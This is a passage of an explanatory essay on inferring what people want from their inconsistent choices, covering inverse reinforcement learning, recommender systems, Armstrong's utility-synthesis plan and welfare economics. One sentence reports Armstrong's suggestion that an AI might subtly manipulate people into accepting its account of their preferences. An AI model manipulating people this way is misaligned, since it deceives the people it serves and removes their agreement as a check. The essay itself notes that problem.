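- Preference: she wanted the cake all along, and on Monday she was only saying what sounded sensible.
- Mistake: she would have preferred fruit, but didn't know that the café had any.
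- Temptation: she preferred to skip the cake until it was in front of her, and will prefer that again tomorrow.

Someone who wanted to help her next Saturday would accordingly order her the cake, tell her about the fruit, or suggest a café without cake.

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that actions alone aren't enough to settle such questions. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article about recommendation algorithms, illustrates the objection with a smoker. An observer who sees him light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of buying another pack.

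### From behaviour to a utility function

Computer scientists have a more elaborate version of revealed preference called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what a person does and works out which reward function would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. A reward function is much like Nora's utility function, except that it scores each step and the person tries to get a high total over time.

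Real people don't choose with perfect consistency, so most versions assume that they make random errors, and fewer of them when more is at stake. A common formula is:

P(cake) = e^(α × U(cake)) / (e^(α × U(cake)) + e^(α × U(fruit)))

Here U is utility, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 0, the person chooses at random. Suppose Nora eats cake on two evenings out of three and fruit on the other. The formula fits her choices if α × (U(cake) − U(fruit)) is about 0.69, so the program infers that she prefers cake and treats her choice of fruit as a mistake.

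But perhaps eating the cake was the mistake. Temptation tends to lead a person to the same choice each time, so a program that allows only for random errors will mistake it for a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

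### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2015, built a program that accounts for false beliefs and temptation as well as preferences. Their simulated walkers look for somewhere to eat on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop.

Alice sets off on the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and she ends up eating there. If she had simply preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the doughnut shop's other branch, which was closer to where she started, and if she had simply preferred the café, she would have kept walking. Her walk makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically and is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning that she expects to give in if she passes the doughnuts, so she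 takes a longer route to the café.

A simplified version shows how much one walk can reveal. Say that a doughnut is worth 6 on arrival. The closer branch is two steps from the start, the branch on Alice's route is three steps away, and the café is five. Call the café's value V, and let k measure how steeply she discounts. Then:

- She sets off for the café, not the closer doughnut branch, so V/(1 + 5k) is more than 6/(1 + 2k).
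- She goes in for a doughnut when the café is two steps further on, so V/(1 + 2k) is less than 6.

| k | Values of the café that fit Alice's walk |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | none |
| 0.5 | 10.5 to 12 |
| 1 | 12 to 18 |
| 2 | 13.2 to 30 |

An observer therefore can't work out V or k without knowing the other, but can rule out many combinations. The café must be worth more to Alice than a doughnut, but not so much more that she would have resisted the doughnut.

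Beth's walk narrows the possible values further. If k is 1 and her detour takes seven steps, the café must be worth more than 16, or she would have settled for the closer doughnut. It must also be worth less than 18, or she could have walked past the doughnuts safely and wouldn't have needed the detour.

The actual program uses probabilities instead of sharp limits, and gives each restaurant a delayed utility as well as an immediate one. It starts with a wide range of possible walkers, who differ in their utilities, beliefs, discounting and random errors, and in whether they are naive or sophisticated. It then calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed walk, and gives more probability to those with a higher likelihood. Very erratic walkers keep some probability, because they could end up anywhere. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may also have been heading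 there without knowing it was closed.

In one case, the program is given three walks by the same person. Two end at a doughnut shop and one at the café, yet the program assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. On the walk to the café she takes the same long route as Beth. That is hard to explain if she prefers doughnuts, whereas temptation could explain the two doughnut visits if she prefers the café. A program that doesn't allow for temptation would infer that she prefers doughnuts and have to treat the café visit as a random error. But 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, and it depends on the initial assumption about how likely erratic behaviour is.

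Evans and colleagues also showed these three walks to 50 people, of whom 54% thought the walker preferred the café. They present this as agreement with their program, but it is weak evidence because 50 coin tosses could easily produce 27 heads. The 54% also isn't comparable to the program's 59% confidence, because if all 50 people had been 59% confident in the café, all of them should have chosen it. The paper gives a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but with 50 people it should be about 14.

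Their other experiments are more convincing. In one, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated temptation as the best explanation for both the doughnut visit and the detour. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing such evidence. False beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking one doughnut branch more than the other, scored higher than temptation for both people and the program. So people may see a lapse as temptation mainly when they already have some idea of what the person wanted.

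This result comes from a toy world with four places to eat. Evans and colleagues call it a first step and say that researchers need more realistic settings and a standard other than human judgment for testing such programs.

### Three accounts of one cake-eater

The program can find preferences in Alice's walk partly because its designers allowed for only a few kinds of walker. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, investigate what an observer could learn without such limits. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if:

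p(R) = π

where π (pi) is the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

Suppose Nora always takes cake when she can have cake or fruit. All three of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How she chooses |
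|---|---|---|---|
| She gets what she wants. | 1 | 0 | She takes whatever has the higher reward. |
| She has no wants. | 0 | 0 | She takes cake regardless of the rewards. |
| She gets what she doesn't want. | −1 | 0 | She takes whatever has the lower reward. |

The three explanations predict the same behaviour, but someone trying to help her would bring her cake under the first, anything at all under the second, and fruit under the third. In fact, *any* reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and always picks cake.

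Hedging doesn't help much either. If the helper tosses a coin to choose between cake and fruit, he loses on average half as much as he would by bringing the wrong one, whichever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes his loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it, and argue as follows:

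1. A planner and a reward function together produce the person's behaviour, so a description of both can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour.
2. Each explanation in the table adds very little to a description of the behaviour, just a short rule such as "take whatever has the higher reward".
3. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation says what Nora wants and, separately, how she falls short of it. That takes extra information, so it is more complex.

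If this is right, preferring simpler explanations favours the silly ones. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which Nora wants the opposite of everything but is so bad at getting it that she eats exactly the same things.

The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the table. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, though there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

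They conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about how people choose or what they want, and that behaviour alone can't justify these assumptions. Some of these assumptions are still better than others. People often agree on when someone is being irrational, so they seem to share many of them already. For example, nobody in the café seriously suspects that Nora hates cake and always tries to get what she hates.

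Asking Nora doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because her answer is also behaviour. Someone who always aimed for what she didn't want might lie about it too. But if the observer assumes that people usually answer such questions sincerely, what she says becomes useful evidence. (Armstrong later relied on people's mental models of their own choices.)

### The unused gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that knowing exactly how a person departs from rationality is generally not enough to determine what she wants from her behavior. This holds even if the observer knows her discount formula, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how often she makes random errors.

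They illustrate inconsistent discounting with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1 to her, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Each happens one step after the last, and she can go home for 0 instead of buying or exercising. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has paid, exercising no longer looks worthwhile:

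−16 + 30/2 = −1

If she is naive, she buys the membership and then goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add someone they call resolute, who keeps to the original plan and exercises.

Even if an observer sees her join and then go home, and knows that she is naive, he can't be sure that she values being fit, because a person with very different wants would do the same. The second row below gives a constructed example.

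| | Buying a membership | Exercising | Benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes joining things | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, buying is also worth 1 to the person who likes joining things, though she plans to go home afterwards. At the gym, exercising is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1 to her. The two people therefore favour the same actions by the same margins and would make random errors equally often, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited records of these decisions.

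The difference matters to a friend who gives future rewards their full value. The person who wants to be fit would be 13 points better off if she exercised than if she never joined, so the friend should encourage her. The other person would get 0.5 from joining and exercising but 1 from joining and going home, so the friend should leave her alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments of the type they study, where every sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps. Whatever a person's rewards are, other rewards would produce the same behaviour under that person's discount formula but call for different choices under a suitably different one. If Nora discounted exponentially and her friend used the same discount rate, the remaining ambiguity wouldn't affect his advice. But if she discounts hyperbolically, he can't avoid inconsistency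 by adopting her formula, and any exponential formula will differ from hers.

The theorem shows that alternative rewards exist, but not that they are plausible. Few people enjoy paying for a gym membership they don't expect to use, so assuming that nobody does would rule out the second row of the table. Observing another kind of choice could also help tell the rewards apart. If the friend offered the benefits of exercise on their own for a price of 10, the person who wants to be fit would accept and the one who likes joining things would refuse. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work on combining observations from several environments, but that work assumed exponential discounting.

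A useful test would be to offer Nora a cake that didn't affect her figure. Another would be to see what she orders well ahead, as Sadoff and colleagues did with groceries. An observer could then estimate how much the weight she gives to healthy food changes when she orders ahead. But he would need another assumption to decide which of the two weights to use when choosing for her.

### Crisps, salad and recommendations

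Video sites, shops and social networks face this problem on a large scale, because they decide what to show people partly from what those people have clicked on or watched. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to the host of a party. If a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host might think he loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume he wanted more.

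In the model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and continues to the next video whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 looks ahead, and decides whether to open the site and, when a video doesn't appeal to system 1, whether to stay.

Suppose a video is worth 2 to system 2 as long as it is still interested, and nothing after that. Every video also takes up time that would be worth 1 elsewhere. These averages follow from the model's assumptions:

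| Version of the site | Chance that a video hooks system 1 | Videos watched with interest | Further videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| More interesting | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Very tempting | 0.9 | 4 | 9 | −5 |

The more interesting and more tempting versions of the site both raise viewing from 4 videos to 7, but the user is better off with the first and worse off with the second. A company that compared only viewing times would see no difference between them. If it then made the site very tempting, the user would foresee the wasted time through system 2 and stop opening the site, so her viewing would fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

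The company in their model is trying to make its users happy, so the harm comes from treating viewing time as a measure of benefit. They prove that this can happen, but how often it does depends on the content and the users. They also note that a good host wouldn't get rid of all the crisps, and that things that appeal to system 1 aren't necessarily bad for people.

But they count only system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and it can be wrong. In Arpaly's example, Emily's impulse to quit her PhD was better founded than her considered plan. A similar model by Anwar and Hardt distinguishes what tempts people from what serves their long-term interests. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026), the model shows that a recommender can exploit the gap between the two by steering people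 towards options that hold their attention but satisfy them little.

Uğurel and Yabe propose that an app should recommend a distant restaurant only if the meal will probably be worth the journey, and otherwise suggest something safer or nothing at all. They test this on simulated travellers, whose true utilities they can look up. A real app would have to estimate those utilities, possibly from the same unreliable choices.

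Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, looks at what users can do to get better recommendations. In this model, system 2 decides whether to watch something and system 1 decides for how long. Suppose a site can show Nora cake videos, which hold her attention longer, or cookery lessons, which are worth more to her. She can teach the algorithm to show her lessons by refusing cake videos, but each refusal costs her something she would have enjoyed. When other users' habits favour cake videos strongly enough, refusing pays off only if she looks far enough ahead. The number of recommendations she must take into account has to be greater than:

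value of a lesson / (value of a lesson − value of a cake video)

If a lesson is worth 10, the threshold rises from 2 recommendations to 10 as the value of a cake video rises from 5 to 9. The threshold is highest when Nora gains the least from each change, so a heavy burden doesn't necessarily mean great harm.

Shirali also proves that a button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. If cake videos are worth 9 and hold Nora's attention twice as long as lessons, and the annoyance of pressing the button subtracts 1, the threshold falls from 10 to 6.5. These theorems assume a simplified game in which users know how much they value everything and the algorithm knows how they will behave.

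### Signals of what people want to want

Brown is concerned with second-order wants, which recommenders may frustrate even when they predict behaviour well. Suppose someone scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. She might enjoy such videos and want more of them, or she might consider them a waste of time and prefer to see something else. She might have hated the video, or she might not have been watching because her spouse was talking to her. A system that records only the twelve seconds will treat all these cases alike.

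Brown concludes that systems relying on such signals frustrate second-order wants by design. That seems right for clicks and viewing times, but other behaviour is more informative. Someone who hides a video or sets a time limit gives at least some evidence of how she wants to spend her time. People's second-order wants also differ. Omar, for example, would miss the cakes if a site stopped showing them.

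In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that recommenders learn mostly from people's quick reactions because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. The recommendations people see then affect what they do next, which gives the algorithm new data. The paper proposes a framework and takes its evidence from other studies.

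Images of thinness can be as tempting as food. Lerman cites evidence from short-video platforms that recommendation algorithms show more material on extreme dieting to users at risk of eating disorders. If Nora lingers over pictures of thin women, a recommender may therefore strengthen her long-term wish to be thin, even though it is responding to her impulses.

### Measurements with real users

An experiment that Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published in 2022 gives some direct evidence that people don't fully endorse their own phone use. Participants could set screen-time limits that were hard to override. Brown reports that 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Like Nora's advance order of fruit, a limit is only weak evidence of a second-order want, but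 it does show that someone would rather not do everything she otherwise would.

In 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues published an audit of Twitter, based on data from 2023, that compared tweets chosen by the platform's algorithm with tweets in chronological order. The algorithm favoured tweets it predicted users would engage with, but users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced angry, partisan content, though it may also have shown people more of what their own side believed. Using stated preferences instead of clicks can therefore correct some errors and introduce others.

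Some evidence supports learning from choices. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than lists of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. However, economists usually calculate such gains from what people buy, so if a shopper buys a cake she had hoped to avoid, it normally counts as a benefit.

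Newer systems try to infer people's motives as well as their preferences. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to connect things a person does on a computer over several days. For example, if someone switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour on keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline, the system could infer that she enjoys setting up productivity tools more than using them.

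Raters scored its conclusions on a scale from −3 to 3. The conclusions averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method, and 1.30 for accuracy, somewhat below the earlier method's 1.72. In a second evaluation, the researchers recorded the computer use of 12 people for at least four days. Actions that an AI assistant proposed based on the inferred motives scored better for meeting the person's underlying needs and equally well for immediate usefulness.

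This was a small test, and people can be wrong about their own motives. The method also doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of the assumptions people use to interpret each other, and the system relies on those assumptions to infer motives from behaviour. If Nora read in the system's output that she eats cake because she is tired of dieting, she might find the explanation convincing even if she had only been hungry.

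## Building one utility function from conflicting wants

Someone who knew all of Nora's motives would still have to decide how much each one should count. In 2019 Armstrong proposed a research plan for how AI systems that act on a person's behalf could do this. The method would produce one utility function for one person at roughly one moment. According to the Future of Life Institute interview, he gave the plan a 10% chance of working and a 95% chance of yielding ideas that would help other approaches to AI safety.

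### From small comparisons to one scale

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, his term for the comparisons a person makes in their head between situations that differ in one respect, such as seeing a film with or without a friend. Nora imagines eating the cake and eating the fruit, and prefers the taste of the cake. She also imagines being thinner, with everything else the same, and prefers that. Armstrong counts these mental comparisons as her preferences, whatever she then says or orders. He admits that this is an assumption, which he needs because he has proved that behaviour alone can't show what a person wants.

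Nora has never made most of the comparisons the AI would need, so it would also use the ones she would make if asked. The questions must be short, because an hour's conversation about pastry might create a new preference. The AI would also have to recognise these comparisons in her brain, or infer them from what she says and does. Armstrong suggests checking such inferences by using them to make predictions. For example, a pattern of brain activity thought to mean hunger should help to predict that she will eat. He considers this the most important part of the project, and better neuroscience would make it easier.

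Some preferences depend on factual mistakes, which Armstrong wants to correct. If Nora wants to be thin only because she thinks it will make her happy, the AI should count her wish to be happy. If she is wrong that being thin would make her happy, the AI should stop steering her towards it.

The AI then groups similar comparisons into general wants, such as a liking for sweet food, and puts them on a common scale. Armstrong says he has found no ideal way to do this. The method he was using gives the best possible outcome a 1 on each want and the average outcome a 0. He would apply it to all possible outcomes, but this example uses only the café's three desserts. The cake scores 6 for taste and the other two score 2 and 7, so the average is 5 and the cake's new score is (6 − 5) / (7 − 5) = 0.5.

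Finally, the AI weights each want by how strongly the person feels about it and adds up the results. Suppose taste gets a weight of 1 and the person's figure gets a weight of 1.8.

| | Taste | Figure | Total, figure × 1.8 | Total, figure × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fruit | −1.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Sundae | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | −1.5 |

With these weights Nora gets the cake. But Armstrong also lets meta-preferences change the weights, and he thinks people often want their long-term desires to count for more. If Nora wants this too, her meta-preference might raise the weight on figure to 2.5, and she would get the fruit. In the original café formula, that change raises w from 1.2 to about 1.7, above the 4/3 at which she switches to fruit.

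Her enjoyment of cake counts as much as before. On the same scale, an exceptional cake with an original taste score of 8 and no effect on her figure would score 1.5 and beat the fruit. Omar likes having his cravings and may not want his long-term wants to count for more. If he doesn't, the weight on them stays at 1.8 and he gets the ordinary cake.

The result also depends on when the AI takes its measurements. If w is 2 at noon and 1 at eight, a utility function for eight o'clock favours cake, while one based on the average favours fruit. Armstrong recognises that a short measurement period gives too much influence to passing urges, while a long one leaves more time for her preferences to drift or for someone to manipulate them.

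### What the combining rule decides

Adding up isn't the only way to combine two wants. Suppose Nora is choosing a policy for the whole year, and each policy has a score for enjoyment and a score for her figure. She could add the two scores or judge each policy by its lower score. She could also use a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on the lower score but gives some credit for the higher one. A common formula for it is:

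smooth minimum = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−kx) + e^(−ky))

Here x and y are the two scores, and a larger k brings the result closer to the ordinary minimum.

| Policy | Scores | Sum | Minimum | Smooth minimum, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always indulge | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Never indulge | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sometimes indulge | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 3.31 |

The sum ranks both extremes above the compromise, while the minimum and this smooth minimum rank the compromise first. But if k is below about 0.08, the smooth minimum ranks the policies in the same order as the sum, so someone who has settled on a smooth minimum still has to choose k.

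By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world. He combines identity preferences more cautiously, for instance with a smooth minimum, because he thinks they are more fragile. If Nora wants to be thin for her health and likes how cake tastes, he would add the two preferences. If she wants to be disciplined and also to be someone who enjoys life, he would try not to sacrifice either. The same two policies could therefore rank differently depending on why she wants to be thin.

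He expects adding the scores to favor a compromise in most cases, since two wants are rarely exact opposites. Whether it does depends on how well moderation satisfies both wants. If Nora enjoys the first slice of the week much more than the seventh, indulging sometimes might score (7, 7), and its total of 14 would beat both extremes. For someone whose craving is mainly kept alive by an occasional slice, it might score only (4, 4).

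A strict minimum has a different fault. It ranks (4, 4) above (3.9, 10), even though the second option is 6 points better on one want and only 0.1 worse on the other. The smooth minimum with k = 1 avoids this, scoring the second option 3.90 and the first 3.31. But both kinds of minimum depend on where each scale starts. Suppose we decide that Nora's figure is already fairly good and add 7 to every figure score. The minimum is now 7 for always indulging, 4 for sometimes and 0 for never, so the top-ranked option changes from sometimes indulging to always indulging. The sums all rise by 7, so their order stays the same.

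### Why he wants a utility function

Armstrong wants to build a utility function for a person mainly because it would be stable, though he doesn't claim that people have one. He also thinks the need to avoid losses like those in his dessert trades pushes people towards consistency anyway. In the interview he says, for example, that some investment bankers have largely trained themselves to maximise expected money within a certain range. He expects this pressure to grow if people learn to edit their own minds, so he would rather build a good utility function deliberately than let one emerge by accident.

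This reasoning is stronger for a powerful AI than for a person choosing dessert. If such a system's goals drifted, the results could be terrible, while Nora can change her mind about cake for decades with little harm. She may also want to change. Armstrong admits that he can't fully account for people's wish to keep improving their values, and that it is hard to tell improvement from random drift.

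He also argues that insisting on a utility function rules out nothing in theory, because the function can depend on time and circumstances. For Nora, we could give fruit a 1 and cake a 0 at noon, and swap the numbers at eight. If she wanted the order in which the waiter offers desserts to affect her choice, we could include that too.

This makes her preferences formally consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who has to act for her. Suppose a friend asks on Monday whether to book a café without cake for Saturday. He should book it according to her utilities on Monday, but cancel according to her utilities on Saturday. The function represents this conflict accurately but doesn't resolve it. The same would be true if she changed her mind because of a craving she hated or a drug in her drink.

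Armstrong has made a similar point himself. He likes chocolate fondue at some times and vegetables at others, and sees nothing inconsistent in that, while a cycle of dieting, overeating and fasting looks more like inconsistency. He finds no sharp line between them. Nora's evening wish for cake could be:

- an error, which we should delete
- a real preference that applies only in the evening, which we should keep
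- a side effect of something else, such as wanting comfort after work, which a hot bath might satisfy as well

If we applied any one reading to everything, we would delete all her preferences, treat every bad mood as beyond question, or reduce her life to a few basic satisfactions. Armstrong would use a person's meta-preferences to choose a reading. Nora might call her evening craving an error, and Omar might call his a real preference. This gives the friend some guidance, but it comes from what Nora thinks of her craving, and the utility function adds nothing to it.

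### Objections to the method

Many steps in the method require a value judgement, including the choice of scale. Instead of giving the average dessert a 0, we could give the worst one a 0 and the best one a 1. Cake would then score 0.8 for taste and 0.5 for figure, and fruit would score 0 and 1. With the same weights as before, 1 and 1.8, the cake's total is 1.7 and the fruit's is 1.8. Nora now gets the fruit, even though her desires haven't changed.

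Armstrong accepts that his choices are partly arbitrary. He is aiming for an adequate result, and he hopes that small changes in the weights will alter the outcome without making it bad. That may be true when there are many wants and reasonable compromises are available, but not when Nora chooses among the three yearly policies by adding up their weighted scores. If her figure counts 1% more than enjoyment, she never eats cake again, and if it counts 1% less, she always indulges, so one of her wants scores 0 in either case.

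Repairing a cycle like Nora's with the cake, pasta and salad raises the same difficulty. Reversing any one of the three preferences gives a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different dish on top. Notes by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) compare two methods of making inconsistent preferences consistent, using seven criteria. Two of the criteria are incompatible, so no method can satisfy all seven.

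A strong meta-preference could also erase a real pleasure. Under Armstrong's default, a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong desire, but he says strong meta-preferences should override his defaults. If Nora were ashamed enough of enjoying food, the AI might reduce the weight of taste to almost nothing, and a person with anorexia might sincerely ask for that. Armstrong says he would trust people's ordinary preferences more when their meta-preferences are terrible. That seems sensible, but it requires someone else to judge which meta-preferences are terrible.

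He sees the same danger in repeated self-improvement. In a thought experiment, he wants to become more compassionate, and so does each improved version of him. He ends up valuing insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally gets rid of people to protect the rocks. Each step follows from the one before, but his original self would have been horrified. So he wants the result to stay close to the person's present preferences rather than the ones she would reach after endless reflection.

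Nora might also reject the result. Armstrong expects most people to reject an AI's account of their preferences, whatever it contains, because someone else worked it out. He has suggested involving people in building it. He has also suggested that, if the utility function seemed safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting it, but then their agreement couldn't serve as a check on it.

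In the interview he described the plan as a pre-release version that still needed experiments. He did not report any tests on real people.

### Counting only unambiguous choices

Economists have a more cautious way to judge what is good for an inconsistent person. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions, these comparisons can't form a cycle. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an overview of the field, the criterion's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on unverifiable assumptions about what people really want.

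Nora sometimes chooses the fruit over the cake and sometimes the cake over the fruit, so neither counts as better for her. But she never chooses the sundae when the fruit or the cake is available. Someone ordering for her should therefore avoid the sundae, but this rule doesn't determine whether he should order the fruit or the cake.

How often the rule gives an answer depends on how much her preferences shift. In the quasi-hyperbolic version of the Saturday dinner, suppose β = 0.5 and the cake is still worth 6, but abstaining is worth R. Before the day, she prefers to abstain if R is above 6, but at the table only if R is above 12. She therefore always chooses cake when R is below 6 and always abstains when it is above 12. In between, her choices disagree and the rule gives no answer. R was 10 in the original example, so the rule gives no answer in the kind of case that made her preferences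 hard to describe.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion can't settle every comparison, and say that it can be refined in principled ways, such as by ignoring choices that someone made while misinformed. But the criterion itself doesn't determine which choices to ignore. If we ignored Nora's choices at the table because the cake was tempting her, we would rank fruit above cake, but if we ignored her choices at noon because she wasn't hungry yet, we would rank cake above fruit.

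A single utility function built from conflicting wants is a standard for judging outcomes, so it makes no prediction that an experiment could refute. Researchers can still apply the idea to real choices. Sadoff and colleagues did something similar when they estimated grocery customers' values using only the foods that customers never exchanged.

### No rational self inside

The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for a person's true preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise "preference purification", which treats a person's inconsistencies as mistakes and tries to work out what she would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes each person has a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

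Suppose Nora takes whichever of two desserts is at the front of the counter. She knows what both desserts are and has made no error in her reasoning, so correcting mistakes may not be enough to determine which dessert she "really" prefers.

*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a defence of purification, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. The article distinguishes reasoning well from having attitudes that fit together, and explains purified preferences in terms of how attitudes fit together. This answers the psychological complaint, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether Nora's purified preference is for cake or fruit, because she would be coherent if she always chose either one.

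According to Collins's review, *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics. Contractarians ask what arrangements people could each agree to for their own benefit, so nobody has to add up how well each person's preferences are satisfied. On this approach, the café should sell both desserts and let Nora choose. That avoids paternalism and is probably the right policy for most dinners. It is less helpful when she asks the café on Monday to refuse her cake on Saturday, because if she then orders cake, the café has to override one of her two choices.

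### Roles, values and later endorsement

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI designers should stop treating preferences as the foundation. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a single number for each option loses those reasons. A person's values may also be incommensurable, in which case a set of scores, or a ranking that leaves some options uncompared, describes them better. The paper adds that a rational agent doesn't have to be coherent across all situations, so an AI could have preferences that are coherent only locally.

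Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an AI should meet standards that suit its role and are agreed on by the people it affects, rather than maximise a person's utility. A café's ordering app would then order Nora the cake she asked for. An assistant she had asked to help with her eating plans might first remind her of Monday's decision, then order whatever she chose. Neither would need an exact value for w. But people would still have to decide how insistent the assistant's reminders should be, and Nora and Omar might want different answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not as a tested system.

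In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should use "thick" models of value, which include why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. They object that meta-preferences and similar repairs rely on standards from outside the theory of preferences, and can exclude distorted preferences without explaining what is valuable about the rest. If someone says she wants to live healthily, for example, the assistant they envision would ask what she means. She might care more about vitality and enjoying physical activity than about her test results.

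Such an assistant might find that Nora wants to be thin only so that she feels energetic, and suggest a walk with friends followed by cake. This could remove the conflict, which reweighting taste and figure can't do. But the paper also says that a model should distinguish values from tastes, fads and addictions. Nora's sweet tooth is a taste, so an assistant that recognised only values might give weight to the company at a birthday party and none to the pleasure of the cake.

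Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, but they report one test of a way to elicit values. Oliver Klingefjord and others had a language model interview people about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants described what they would attend to when deciding, then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging for group decisions on divisive subjects, but it doesn't show that the method finds one person's values accurately or would help that person choose between cake and fruit.

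Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the fact that an AI can change what people want. They model a person's preferences as layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that shift as she uses the system. The AI tries to improve her well-being within several limits, which they call meta-preferences. In Armstrong's method a meta-preference changes how much a want counts, whereas here it rules out some of the things an AI might do. One limit concerns conflict between the layers:

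D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Here D is the amount of conflict at each step, γ can make later conflict count for less, and ε is the most total conflict the system may allow. Suppose each dinner with cake on the menu causes Nora 1 unit of conflict, γ is 1 and ε is 3 for the week. An assistant planning five dinners out would have to choose cafés without cake at least twice.

The system could also reduce the conflict by persuading her to stop caring about her figure or to stop enjoying cake. Another limit therefore restricts how far and how fast the system may change her preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. The right comparison depends on the context. For a system that teaches people, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor.

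They also require that the person not regret what happened too much, judging by her preferences at the end of the period. If the period ends the next morning, Nora may wish she had eaten the fruit. If it ends years later, and Kivetz and Keinan are right about regret, she may wish she had enjoyed more cake. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their condition depends on the chosen endpoint, and that regret over a longer window is an alternative. They leave the measures and limits open and report no experiment, so anyone building an assistant on their plan would still have to decide which of Nora's later preferences it should use.
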